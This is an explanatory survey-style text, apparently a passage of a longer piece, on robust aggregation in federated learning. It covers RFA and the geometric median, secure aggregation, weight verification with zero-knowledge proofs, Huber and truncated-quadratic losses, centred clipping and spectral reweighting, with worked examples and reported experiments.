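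*Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen et al., 2016) gives an algorithm that is faster in theory, with a running time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the input, even at high precision. Pillutla and colleagues call it a landmark theoretical construction but consider its practical use unclear. A Weiszfeld pass already takes time proportional to the number of clients times the number of parameters, so a few passes take little computation. Under secure aggregation, arithmetic is a minor concern anyway, and the main aim is to keep the number of exchanges between the server and the clients low.

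### Secure aggregation

A server that never receives raw data can still learn about it from individual updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by masking each update with random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 12 and 30, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count. The clients privately agree on a random mask, say 95. The first adds it and sends 7, and the second subtracts it and sends 35. Each masked number on its own is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, but their sum is 42, the correct total. The protocol that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017 extends this idea to vectors and many clients.

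The masks cancel because the server only adds. A robust rule cannot be a weighted sum with fixed weights, since one client can manipulate any such sum, and other functions are much harder to compute on hidden inputs. Pillutla and colleagues estimate that hiding n updates of d numbers each requires sending on the order of n log n extra numbers for a sum, but at least nd log n for a general non-linear function. For 1,000 clients and a model with a million parameters, ignoring constant factors, that is about ten thousand extra numbers for a sum and ten billion for the other functions, compared with one billion in the updates themselves. They conclude that existing techniques can provide any two of robustness, privacy and low communication, but not all three, and present RFA as a compromise.

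Weiszfeld's algorithm suits this setting because each pass ends in a weighted average, and a client can compute its weight from just its own update and the current guess. In the version by Pillutla and colleagues, the server broadcasts the current guess z, and each client i computes its weight β_i from the distance between z and its update x_i. The clients then put β_ix_i and β_i into secure sums, and the server divides the total of the β_ix_i by the total of the β_i to get the next z. The server never learns an individual update, distance or weight.

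Each pass requires one secure average. Federated Averaging needs one per training round and RFA uses three, so RFA needs about three times as much communication. The three averages must run one after another because clients need the new z to compute their next weights. A phone must therefore stay connected for longer and keep its update unchanged throughout.

Secure sums protect a client less well when it has most of the weight. If the current guess is very close to one client's update, that client's β_i is much larger than the others, and the weighted average is nearly equal to its private update. Pillutla and colleagues therefore include in their definition of privacy a limit s on any client's share of the weight in every pass. No low limit can hold for a hospital with 55% of the total weight. Because it has more than half the weight, its update is the geometric median, so the server will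 see it at the end however well the protocol hides the inputs.

### Who checks the weights?

RFA gets its robustness from the weights β_i, which the clients compute themselves. Pillutla and colleagues assume that every client, even a corrupted one, computes its weights correctly. A corrupted client may train on poisoned data or choose an arbitrary update, but it must then keep that update fixed and report the right weight in each pass.

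In the four-corner example, if the attacker reports its correct weight of 0.0102 in the third pass, the aggregate ends at 1.03. If it reports a weight 1,000 times as large, the aggregate ends at 79.6. The server receives only the sum of the weights, which is then 12.8 instead of 2.6, so it cannot tell which client is responsible.

No choice of weights can fix this, because the last step is always an average, to which a dishonest client can contribute whatever it likes. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built from secure averages in this way can withstand Byzantine clients, by which they mean clients that also cheat during aggregation. Assuming that clients follow the aggregation procedure honestly is reasonable for broken sensors and bad data, but much less so for an attacker who controls the software on a phone, since an attacker who can replace the update can usually replace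 the weight too. They suggest running the aggregation code in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot alter.

Another approach is to make clients prove that they calculated correctly. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a calculation is right without seeing the private numbers in it. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs in a system where each client computes its own weight, as in RFA. The weights follow an existing rule called FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset to get a reference update. A client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The client encrypts its update and proves that the weight matches the encrypted update.

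Because the clients compute the weights, the server only has to add encrypted numbers. Fan and colleagues report that encryption supporting only addition is often at least 85 times faster than encryption supporting any calculation, and that their whole system is about 100 times faster than existing solutions. Earlier systems checked much less and still had high overhead. Most verified only that an update vector was not too long, and one, EIFFeL, needs communication that grows with the square of the number of clients.

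*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) also has clients prove a cosine score against a benchmark model, and the server uses the scores to select local models. A cosine is easy to express in the additions and multiplications that these proofs handle. RFA's weight is not much more complicated. Away from the floor ν, the server could check that β_i²‖z − x_i‖² = w_i², which also needs only additions and multiplications. But z changes with every pass, so a client would need three proofs per training round, plus a guarantee that all three concern the same update. FLTrust needs only one proof because its reference stays the same throughout a round.

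The server may also be dishonest. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have the server prove that it excluded outliers and combined the remaining updates according to the published rule. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested, and accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack. Their server sees every update unencrypted, so the system solves a different problem from RFA's.

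Lesaignoux and colleagues filter by cosine similarity, which needs only one comparison with a threshold per client. They avoid medians and sorting because a proof must not reveal which way any comparison went, so every comparison has to take as long as the slowest possible case. This would make a coordinate-wise median slow, because it needs many comparisons for each of the model's parameters.

### How RFA performed in experiments

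Pillutla and colleagues compared RFA with Federated Averaging on two tasks in which the clients' data differ. The first uses EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each of 1,000 clients holds one writer's characters, with a median of 160 training images per client. The researchers trained a linear model and a convolutional neural network, a standard type of network for images. In the second task, a recurrent neural network reads 20 characters of Shakespeare and predicts the next one. Each of the 628 clients holds the lines of one role, which provide between 90 and 70,600 training examples.

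A tenth of the clients took part in each round on EMNIST, and a twentieth on Shakespeare. Pillutla and colleagues ran each simulation five times. They tuned the learning rate for Federated Averaging on clean data and reused it for RFA, which if anything favours Federated Averaging.

The experiments covered two kinds of corruption. In the main comparisons, corrupted clients held up to a quarter of the total weight. In the first kind, they trained on inverted images or reversed text but kept the original labels. In the second, they sent updates that made the weighted mean the negative of what it would otherwise have been.

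On corrupted data, RFA was more robust than Federated Averaging with the linear model, but Federated Averaging did as well or better with the convolutional network, where RFA did not converge within its communication budget. The two methods performed identically on the Shakespeare dataset. Pillutla and colleagues remark that nobody understands well how neural networks behave when they train on corrupted data. If inverted images barely harm the network trained with Federated Averaging, a robust rule can improve it only slightly.

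The attack on the mean gave a much clearer result. Federated Averaging diverged in every case except Shakespeare with 1% corruption, where a corrupted client appeared in only about one round in twenty. RFA still converged with a quarter of the weight corrupted. Because this attack targets the mean, the result shows that RFA removes the mean's known weakness, but it is little evidence of how RFA would perform against an attacker who designs updates against the geometric median.

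A few RFA runs with only 10 or 50 clients per round diverged when a quarter of the weight was corrupted. Random selection explains this, at least for the smaller groups. The geometric median breaks down when half of the weight is corrupted. If a quarter of all clients are corrupted and the server draws 10 at random, at least half of those 10 will be corrupted in about 8% of rounds.

With little or no corruption, RFA made the same progress per training round as Federated Averaging, but each round took three secure averages. Three was a compromise, because fewer were faster when corruption was low and more worked better when it was high.

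### Can one pass be enough?

In later work, Pillutla and colleagues tested a single-pass version of RFA, which needs no more secure averages than Federated Averaging. It starts from the zero vector, so each client's weight is 1/max(ν, ‖x_i‖). Larger updates get less weight, so an attacker gains almost nothing by sending an enormous one. Even with one pass, RFA was more robust than the plain average on EMNIST.

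However, a very short update can dominate the aggregate. Suppose the updates are parameter changes, 99 honest clients send changes of length one, and a corrupted client sends exactly zero. With ν = 10⁻⁶, the corrupted client's weight is a million and each honest client's is one, so the aggregate has a length of at most 0.0001 and the model hardly changes in that round. The corrupted client has computed its weight correctly, so a proof of the weight would not catch it. A larger ν or more passes would limit the damage.

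In the later tests, RFA with three passes was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than Federated Averaging on EMNIST when no clients were corrupted, because the geometric median gives less weight to honest writers with unusual handwriting as well as to attackers. Pillutla and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.3 points by splitting the model in two. The clients share one part, which the server aggregates robustly, and each client keeps the other part on its own device, where it can adapt to that writer's handwriting.

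## Which other convex losses lie between the mean and the geometric median?

The plain average and the geometric median solve the same kind of problem. In both, the server picks a loss φ that turns the distance from a candidate z to an update into a cost, and minimises the total

φ(‖z − x_1‖) + φ(‖z − x_2‖) + … + φ(‖z − x_n‖).

Suppose the aggregate minimises the sum of φ(d) over clients, where d is a client's distance from the aggregate. Choosing φ(d) = d²/2 gives the mean, and φ(d) = d gives the geometric median. For other choices of φ, a client at distance d likewise pulls on the aggregate with force φ′(d). These pulls cancel at the minimiser, so the aggregate is a weighted average of the client updates, with weights proportional to φ′(d)/d.

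| Loss | φ(d) | Pull | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (mean) | d²/2 | d | 1 |
| Distance (geometric median) | d | 1 | 1/d |
| Huber, d ≤ T | d²/2 | d | 1 |
| Huber, d > T | Td − T²/2 | T | T/d |
| Truncated quadratic, d ≤ T | d²/2 | d | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic, d > T | T²/2 | 0 | 0 |

The truncated quadratic is the only loss in the table that is not convex. The total is convex whenever φ is convex and nondecreasing. Because the slope of a convex function never falls, a client's pull under a convex loss never weakens as its update moves further away. A convex loss can therefore at best hold a remote attacker's pull constant, as the Huber loss and the plain distance do, and a designer who wants the pull to fall back to zero must give up convexity.

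The coordinate-wise median, a close relative of the geometric median, minimises the sum of absolute differences |z_j − x_ij| over all clients i and parameters j. The problem is also convex, but each client pulls the aggregate with force one along every axis, whatever the distance. In the four-corner example with an attacker at (100, 0.5), the first coordinates are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 100, so the aggregate is (1, 0.5). That is 0.5 from the honest average, compared with 0.31 for the geometric median.

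*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) introduced gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median and proved error rates for it. With s examples per client and N in total, the error is of order δ/√s + 1/√N + 1/s for a fixed number of parameters. The last term does not affect the order when each client has at least as many examples as there are clients, but phones often have fewer. The error can also grow with the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that it can be √d times the best achievable if the gradients are assumed only to have bounded covariance, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters.

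### The Huber loss

The Huber loss treats updates within a threshold distance T of the aggregate as the mean does, and more distant ones as the geometric median does. Zhao and colleagues extended it from single numbers to vectors and used it to aggregate gradients. Their aggregate becomes the mean as T grows and the geometric median as T shrinks to zero.

Suppose one attacker is far to the right of the square and all four corners are within T of the aggregate (x, 0.5). The corners pull left with a combined force of 4(x − 0.5), and the attacker pulls right with force T. These forces balance when x = 0.5 + T/4.

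| Threshold T | First coordinate, attacker at (100, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.53 or less | 0.812 (the geometric median) |
| 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 79.6 or more | 20.4 (the mean) |

The best threshold T here is about 0.88, which works better than either extreme. At that value, the circle of radius T around the aggregate only just contains the honest updates. A larger threshold strengthens the attacker's pull with no benefit. A smaller one weakens that pull, but also weakens the pull of the honest clients on the far side, which keeps the aggregate from moving further towards the attacker.

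The same calculation works for any number of clients. If every honest update is within T of the aggregate, the honest clients' combined pull is n − f times the distance from the aggregate to the honest average. The combined pull of the f corrupted clients is at most fT, so the aggregate is at most fT/(n − f) from the honest average. When T is too small for this bound to apply, the breakdown point is still one half, because every honest client pulls with the full force T when the aggregate is far enough away.

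The Huber aggregate is more accurate than the geometric median when all clients are honest. If every update also lies within T of the mean, the Huber aggregate equals the mean. With four honest clients at 0 and a fifth at 10, the Huber aggregate is 1 at T = 4 and reaches the mean, 2, at T = 8, while the geometric median stays at 0.

With skewed data, this difference persists however many clients take part. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of a distribution on the numbers above 1 with density 3/x⁴. Its mean is 1.5 but its median is about 1.26, because the long tail affects only the mean. The Huber centre of the same distribution is 1.41 at T = 1 and 1.49 at T = 5. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also trained a digit classifier, with no attackers, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The geometric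 and coordinate-wise medians reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they treated the gradients from the other digits as outliers.

RFA, the method of Pillutla and colleagues, already uses a Huber loss. Dividing the Huber loss with threshold ν by ν and adding ν/2 gives

- d²/(2ν) + ν/2 for d ≤ ν,
- (νd − ν²/2)/ν + ν/2 = d for d > ν.

This is exactly RFA's smoothed distance, and multiplying a loss by a positive factor or adding a constant does not change its minimiser. RFA is therefore Huber aggregation with T = 10⁻⁶, which is small enough that RFA behaves as a geometric median. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) derives this smoothing from the Moreau envelope, a general smoothing method. Applying the same method to the sum of absolute differences gives a smooth approximation of the coordinate-wise median.

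### Choosing the threshold without counting attackers

To set T just wide enough for the honest updates, the server needs to know how far they spread. Zhao and colleagues first assume that all clients draw their data from the same source. A gradient averaged over s examples then differs from the true gradient by roughly √(d/s), because averaging shrinks random errors by a factor of √s. They set T to a constant times √((d/s) ln(N/p)), where p is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of corrupted clients, f, because T doesn't depend on it, but it does need to know the scale of the honest noise, which is included in the constant.

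With this threshold, the aggregated gradient has an error of order

(δ/√(s(1 − 2δ)) + 1/√N) · √(d ln(N/p)).

The first term is the attackers' contribution. For small δ it is about what the simple bound fT/(n − f) gives, since T is of order √(d/s) and f/(n − f) is close to δ. The second term is the sampling error that would remain even if the server removed every corrupted client. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the geometric median of batch averages, whose known error bound grows with √δ instead of δ. At δ = 1%, ignoring constants, that means a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

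For a fixed number of parameters d, the dependence on δ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when δ is small, but the dependence on d is not optimal. Honest updates in a large model are far apart because they have many coordinates, so T must also be large, which lets attackers shift the aggregate further. More elaborate estimators avoid this but take much longer to compute. Zhao and colleagues cite a hardness result suggesting that no fast method can be optimal in both δ and d.

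Zhao and colleagues give clients with less data a higher threshold. They multiply client i's loss by its number of examples, s_i, and set T_i = T_0 + M/√s_i, where T_0 and M are constants. A gradient computed from many examples should be close to the truth, so being far from the others is more suspicious in a large client than in a small one, whose gradient may be far off by chance. In their experiments they drop T_0 and use T_i = 2/√s_i, which caps client i's pull at 2√s_i. The cap for a phone with 10,000 photographs is then about 32 times the cap for a phone with ten, although it has 1,000 times the data. The cap also limits what a client gains by overstating its data, because it has to quadruple its claim to double its maximum pull. The guarantee still requires that corrupted clients be a small share of all clients and hold a small share of the examples, and it worsens faster as either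 share nears one half.

If the clients' data differ, the error bound gains a term proportional to δ, to the differences between clients, and to d ln(N/p). More data per client does not reduce this term. Zhao and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to moderate heterogeneity.

They tested the method with 500 clients on a linear regression and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They corrupted 20% of the clients in both tests, and also ran MNIST with 40% corrupted. They designed one of the four attacks against the Huber rule. It moves every coordinate of a gradient by T/√d, so the whole update moves by exactly T, the shortest distance at which it has the maximum pull. The Huber rule did better overall than the two medians, the trimmed mean and Krum, a rule that selects a single update, although they gave all the other rules the true number of attackers.

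Zhao and colleagues compute the aggregate by repeating a weighted average, as Weiszfeld's algorithm does, but with weights min(1, T_i/distance) instead of 1/distance. The weights never exceed one, which avoids division by zero when a guess lands on an update. With T = 1 and the mean, (20.4, 0.5), as the starting point, the first three passes match those of Weiszfeld's algorithm because every update is still more than 1 away from the guess. The fifth pass reaches 0.75.

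### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues arrived at nearly the same rule from another direction. In *centred clipping*, the server starts from a guess v and looks at each difference x_i − v. It shortens any difference longer than T to length T, and then adds the average of the results to v:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, T/‖x_i − v‖).

The clipped difference is client i's pull under the Huber loss, so the sum is the negative gradient of the Huber objective. Centred clipping is therefore gradient descent on that objective with step size 1/n. In the four-corner example with T = 1, starting from the honest average, the first coordinate goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, and converges to 0.75.

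*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) states that when centred clipping has converged, the clipped differences sum to zero. This is the balance condition for the Huber loss. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then proved that centred clipping and minimising the Huber loss are equivalent and that both have a breakdown point of one half. The original proof for centred clipping covered only δ up to 0.1.

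Wang and colleagues use convex conjugates, a way of rewriting a loss with an extra variable. For the Huber loss, the rewriting is

φ(‖v‖) = the minimum over u of ½‖v − u‖² + T‖u‖.

One can read u_i as an estimate of the corruption in client i's update, with a penalty of T per unit of length. With z fixed, the minimising u_i is the part of x_i − z beyond length T. With the u_i fixed, the minimising z is the average of the corrected updates x_i − u_i, which is the centred-clipping step. Alternating between these two steps never increases the Huber objective.

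The equivalence concerns the procedure's end point, and a server may stop well before reaching it. By default, Karimireddy and colleagues take a single step from the previous round's aggregate, and they add momentum to counter attacks that build up over many rounds. One step moves the guess by at most T, which limits the damage when the starting point is good but slows progress when it is poor. Starting from the mean at (20.4, 0.5) with T = 1, the server needs more than 30 steps, while the weighted average needs five.

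A single step suits secure aggregation well because each client can clip its own difference and the server needs only the sum. A corrupted client might skip the clipping, but requiring a proof that its vector has norm at most T would be enough to prevent this, since an honest client could have produced any such vector from some update. RFA would need a proof of the correct weight in every pass.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they varied the clipping radius from 0.1 to 1,000. This seems to conflict with the four-corner example, where T = 10 is far worse than T = 1. The radius matters most when an attacker sends large vectors, and Wang and colleagues note that the attacks in those earlier tests sent vectors no larger than the honest ones, which may explain the difference.

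### A bias that grows with heterogeneity

An attacker at a constant distance and direction keeps pulling on a Huber aggregate with force T, so the aggregate stays off-centre even if the server starts from the true honest average. Wang and colleagues calculate by how much. They choose T so that T² equals (1 − δ)/δ times the sum of the honest variance V and the squared error of the current guess. For δ below a limit that depends on the data, and with all the attackers pulling in one direction, the squared distance from the aggregate to the honest average is then

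δV/(1 − 2δ).

This is one eighth of the variance when 10% of clients are corrupted, a third at 20% and three quarters at 30%. If the attackers pull in different directions, their effects partly cancel and the error is smaller.

In the four-corner example, V is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, so the formula gives a distance of 0.41 with a threshold of 1.63. A threshold of 0.88 would have cut the distance to 0.22. Part of the bias therefore comes from how Wang and colleagues set T, but no threshold removes the bias entirely.

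Wang and colleagues' formula for T contains δ, and they write that Huber aggregation requires knowing the number of corrupted clients, whereas Zhao and colleagues present not needing it as an advantage. They disagree because their assumptions differ. Zhao and colleagues assume that extreme honest gradients are very rare, so one radius covers nearly all honest gradients. Wang and colleagues set T by the variance, which gives less information about how far out an honest update may lie. A wide threshold is then sensible when attackers are few, and their formula starts at about ten standard deviations for δ = 1% and two for δ = 20%.

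### What if remote updates had no pull at all?

Statisticians call a loss *redescending* if an observation's pull on the estimate falls to zero as the observation moves away. *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination* (2024) contrasts such losses with the Huber loss, which gives every observation some weight, however distant. The truncated quadratic that Wang and colleagues propose is the most abrupt version. A client contributes half its squared distance if that distance is at most T, and T²/2 otherwise. In effect, the server can discard any update by adding a fixed penalty of T²/2 to the objective.

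With T = 1 and the attacker at (100, 0.5), the truncated loss is smallest exactly at the honest average, (0.5, 0.5). At that point the four corners contribute 0.25 each and the discarded attacker contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The truncated loss has removed the bias of the Huber loss, which gives 0.75 for the first coordinate.

It has also added five local minima. One is the attacker's own update, where the server discards all four honest clients and the objective is 2.0. The others are the midpoints of the square's sides, where the objective is 1.75. At (0, 0.5), for example, the two right-hand corners are 1.12 away, too far to pull the aggregate back to the centre. The objective is flat anywhere more than 1 from every update, so a server that starts from the mean, (20.4, 0.5), finds a gradient of zero and never moves.

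A nearby attacker can do more harm than a remote one. If it sends (1.8, 0.5), the total loss is lowest when the estimate keeps the attacker and the two right-hand corners and discards the two honest clients on the left. The global minimum moves to (1.27, 0.5), where the total loss is 1.46, compared with 1.50 at the honest average. This displacement of 0.77 is about three times the 0.25 that the Huber loss allows at the same threshold. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues may or may not reach this minimum, depending on where it starts. It returns to the honest average from the geometric median but ends at (1.27, 0.5) from the coordinate-wise median.

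A threshold of 1 is too low for this square because it allows the honest group to split. At T = 2, splitting no longer helps, and the attacker's best position moves the global minimum by 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the Huber loss. Truncation gives complete protection from obvious outliers but hardly any extra protection from an attacker who stays close to the honest group.

With a convex loss, none of this depends on the starting point. Any point where the pulls balance is a global minimum, so other parties can check the server's answer without repeating its work. Gorbunov and colleagues rely on this in a system where volunteers train a model on public data with no trusted server. Each volunteer aggregates one slice of the gradient. After a volunteer commits to its result, the others draw a random direction, and each announces how far its clipped difference extends along it. These numbers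 must add up to zero. With the truncated loss, the same check would accept the attacker's update, or any point in the flat region, as the aggregate.

### Starting points and experiments

The usual remedy is to start with a nearly convex loss. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation with extreme values, warns that local minima can form around clusters of outliers and that an algorithm will land in one if the initial scale is too tight. It starts with a wide scale, where the loss is almost quadratic, and shrinks it gradually. This works in the four-corner example with the attacker at (100, 0.5). If we start at the mean with a threshold of T = 50, the four corners fall within the threshold and the attacker does not, so the aggregate moves to (0.5, 0.5) and stays there as T shrinks to 1.

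Wang and colleagues get a similar effect by letting T depend on the current guess. They estimate the honest average by the coordinate-wise median and the variance from the typical distance to that median in each coordinate, and the threshold grows when the guess is far from the estimated centre. At (20.4, 0.5) the threshold would be about 39, again enough to reach the corners but not the attacker. The non-convex rule thus depends on a convex one for a rough estimate of the centre. It also needs a value for f, but setting f to just under half the clients gave about the same accuracy as using the true number.

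Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on data partly sorted by label, so that the clients' data differed. The table shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when 4 of 25 clients were corrupted and 40% of the data was sorted.

| Rule | Enlarged reversed average | Reversed gradients | Small hidden shifts | Copying an honest client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
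| Geometric median | 54.7 | 62.3 | 53.3 | 69.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 51.2 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| Huber | 42.2 | 59.8 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 68.2 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.9 |

The truncated loss has by far the best result in the first column, where corrupted clients send the honest clients' average update, reversed and magnified. Earlier work used a factor of 0.1 for this attack. Wang and colleagues raised it, to almost 16 in this case, to make the corrupted updates outliers, which should favour a rule that discards outliers. The Huber rule is slightly ahead in the last two columns, where the corrupted updates stay within the spread of the honest ones.

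The results on MNIST follow the same pattern. With 5 of 20 clients corrupted and half the data sorted, the truncated loss scored at least 95.0% under all six attacks. The Huber rule scored 9.8% under reversed gradients, no better than guessing, and 32.3% under the magnified attack, where its results varied hugely between runs. It beat the truncated loss under small hidden shifts, by 95.9% to 95.0%, and by a wider margin with seven corrupted clients, 94.3% to 91.5%.

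Wang and colleagues attribute the Huber rule's failures to its bias, which accumulates from round to round. That cannot be the whole explanation, because by their theorem the bias grows with the number of attackers, yet under the magnified attack the Huber rule did better as attackers were added. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 11.3% with two attackers, 35.8% with three and 42.2% with four. A possible reason is that each corrupted client sends a larger vector when there are fewer of them. A fully converged Huber aggregate with a fixed threshold would be insensitive to that size, but the experiments stopped after ten iterations, and the estimated threshold may also have been too wide. Convexity alone is not enough to cause such a collapse either. In the MNIST test with five corrupted clients, the coordinate-wise median, which is also convex, kept 88.1% accuracy under the magnified attack and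 93.6% under reversed gradients.

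## Can the server optimise the clients' weights directly?

The mean, the geometric median and the Huber aggregate are all weighted averages, with weights that follow from the distances between the updates and the aggregate. A server can also treat the weights as the unknowns and look for w_1, …, w_n that make the average z = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n trustworthy, while limiting how much weight any client can get.

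### What a cap on the weights achieves

*Capped weights* are non-negative, sum to one, and never exceed a fixed cap. The usual cap is 1/(n − f), so any f clients can hold at most f/(n − f) of the total weight. With 20 clients, four of them corrupted, the cap is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the corrupted clients can hold at most 0.25 of the total.

That is more than the 0.2 they would have in a plain average, so the cap does not weaken attackers by itself. It prevents the server from relying on a handful of clients, since at least 16 of the 20 must have some weight, but the server can still drop any four. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, point out that every set of capped weights is a mixture of weightings that drop f clients and average the rest equally. There are 4,845 ways to drop four clients out of 20, and about 5 × 10²⁰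 ways to drop 20 out of 100, which is too many to try. But the capped weights form a convex set that contains all of these weightings, and the server can search that set continuously.

The server also needs an objective, because a client with a weight of only 0.001 and an update a million units long still moves the aggregate by 1,000 units. The objective therefore has to penalise distant updates, or weightings that leave the updates widely spread.

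The simplest objective is the weighted sum of squared distances to some fixed centre. This is linear in the weights, so the server gives the n − f nearest updates the full 1/(n − f) each and drops the others. In a large model, an attacker can easily evade this rule. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest updates vary independently in each of them, with variance one. Each honest update then lies about √1,000,000 = 1,000 from the centre. If 10 of 100 clients are corrupted and all send the same point, 1,000 from the centre, their distances match those of the honest updates. Yet they shift a plain average by 100, because their deviations point the same way, while the honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel.

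### Measuring the spread in the worst direction

Direction gives these attackers away. For any unit vector v, the server can project the updates onto v and compute the weighted variance of the resulting numbers. The weighted covariance matrix,

S(w) = w_1(x_1 − z)(x_1 − z)ᵀ + … + w_n(x_n − z)(x_n − z)ᵀ,

contains all these variances. Its largest eigenvalue, λ(w), is the highest variance in any direction, and the top eigenvector is that direction. In the example, the variance along the attackers' direction is about 90,000, while the honest updates alone have a variance of at most about 11,000 in any direction.

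The main formulation is therefore to minimise λ(w) over the capped weights. Statisticians developed it to estimate the mean of a sample with corrupted entries. In federated learning, each update is one sample point.

A short argument shows why a small λ certifies a good aggregate. Let the corrupted clients hold a share t of the weight. Along some direction, let Δ be the gap between their weighted mean and the honest clients' weighted mean. The corrupted clients then shift the aggregate by tΔ, but the gap also creates a variance of at least t(1 − t)Δ². Since no variance exceeds λ,

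(tΔ)² ≤ λ · t/(1 − t).

Attackers can only move the aggregate far by creating a large spread, and the server can measure that spread.

The weighting may also have taken weight from some honest clients, which moves their mean away from the honest average h. In h, every honest client has weight 1/(n − f), the most the cap allows, so the total taken from honest clients is exactly t. The same argument applies, with the honest updates' own largest variance λ_H in place of λ. Adding the two errors and using t ≤ f/(n − f) gives

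‖z − h‖ ≤ √(f/(n − 2f)) · (√λ + √λ_H).

Dropping exactly the corrupted clients is one of the options, so the best weights have λ ≤ λ_H. The error is therefore at most 2√(f/(n − 2f)) · √λ_H, or 1.15√λ_H for 20 clients with four corrupted. The bound is finite as long as the honest clients are a majority. Oliveira and colleagues call this link between spread and error a *spectral signature*, and prove a version of it for the true mean of the honest points' distribution.

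In the four-corner example, with cap 1/4, an attacker at (100, 0.5) gets weight zero and the aggregate is exactly the honest average, with λ = 0.25. If the attacker is at (1.2, 0.5) instead, the server can lower λ to 0.22 by giving it a full quarter of the weight and halving the weights of the two left-hand corners. This moves the aggregate to (0.8, 0.5). Along this line, the attacker moves the aggregate most, by 0.33, when its first coordinate is just below 1.33. Beyond that point, it has no influence. The geometric median allowed a shift of 0.31 in the same direction and the best Huber threshold allowed 0.22, so in two dimensions the spectral rule has no advantage against this attacker.

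The server may also exclude an honest client whose data are unusual. If four clients send 0 and an honest fifth sends 10, a server that minimises the variance and allows for one corrupted client drops the fifth, because the remaining four values have zero variance.

### Convex with a fixed centre, non-convex with a moving one

If the server measures the spread around a fixed point c instead of the weighted mean, the problem is convex, because the second moment around c in any given direction is linear in the weights and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The problem is then a *semidefinite program* (SDP), which has a linear objective and a constraint that some matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

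When the centre is the weighted mean, the objective subtracts a term that is quadratic in the weights, so it is not convex. For example, two points at 0 and 1 with weights w and 1 − w have variance w(1 − w), which is largest at w = 1/2 and zero at both ends. The attacker at (1.2, 0.5) exploits this lack of convexity. The honest weighting with λ = 0.25 is still a local minimum, but there is a lower minimum that includes the attacker, and the objective rises only slightly between the two.

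Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published one of the first efficient methods in 2016. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, describe the 2016 method's convex program as essentially the SDP with the true mean as its centre. The true mean is unknown, so the method cannot solve the program directly. It repeatedly looks for a direction with too much variance, uses it to rule out part of the set of weights, and passes the remainder to the ellipsoid algorithm. This general algorithm for convex problems runs in polynomial time but is impractically slow in high dimensions.

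Cheng and colleagues replace the true mean in the SDP with a guess. If the guess is close, the SDP has a small optimal value, and its weights give a more accurate estimate than the guess. If the guess is far off, every honest point contributes the squared error of the guess in the direction of that error, and no reweighting can remove it. The optimal value is then large, and the dual solution, which shows that no weights could do better, also indicates where the true mean lies. The method uses the dual solution to find a new guess that is closer by a constant factor, then solves the SDP again.

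In the four-corner example, the optimal value is 0.25 around the honest average and 396.26 around the plain mean, (20.4, 0.5). The difference is the square of 19.9, the plain mean's error as a guess at the honest average.

Cheng and colleagues exploit the structure of these SDPs to solve them faster. For N points with d coordinates, their algorithm takes time roughly proportional to N × d, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the corrupted fraction. Earlier methods with the same accuracy could take time proportional to N × d². For 1,000 updates of a million parameters, that means 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁵, before constants.

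### Why does simple reweighting work on a non-convex problem?

Many later methods avoid SDPs and attack the non-convex problem directly. In each step, the server computes the weighted mean z and the top eigenvector v, gives each client the score

s_i = (v · (x_i − z))²,

and lowers the weights of clients with high scores. In the four-corner example with equal starting weights, v is horizontal. The left-hand corners score 416, the right-hand corners 376 and the attacker at (100, 0.5) scores 6,336. If the server multiplies each weight by one minus the ratio of the score to the highest score, the attacker's weight drops to zero. The cap then forces every corner to 1/4, and the server has recovered the honest average in one step.

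Oliveira and colleagues explain why such steps usually lead to a good answer, by way of a second problem that the server cannot see. This hidden objective measures the spread around the true mean μ and subtracts the true covariance. It is convex, because its centre is fixed. The visible and the hidden spread are closely related, since

(second moment around μ) = S(w) + (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ.

The visible matrix underestimates the hidden one by the square of the aggregate's error, so gradients of the visible objective can approximate those of the hidden convex objective.

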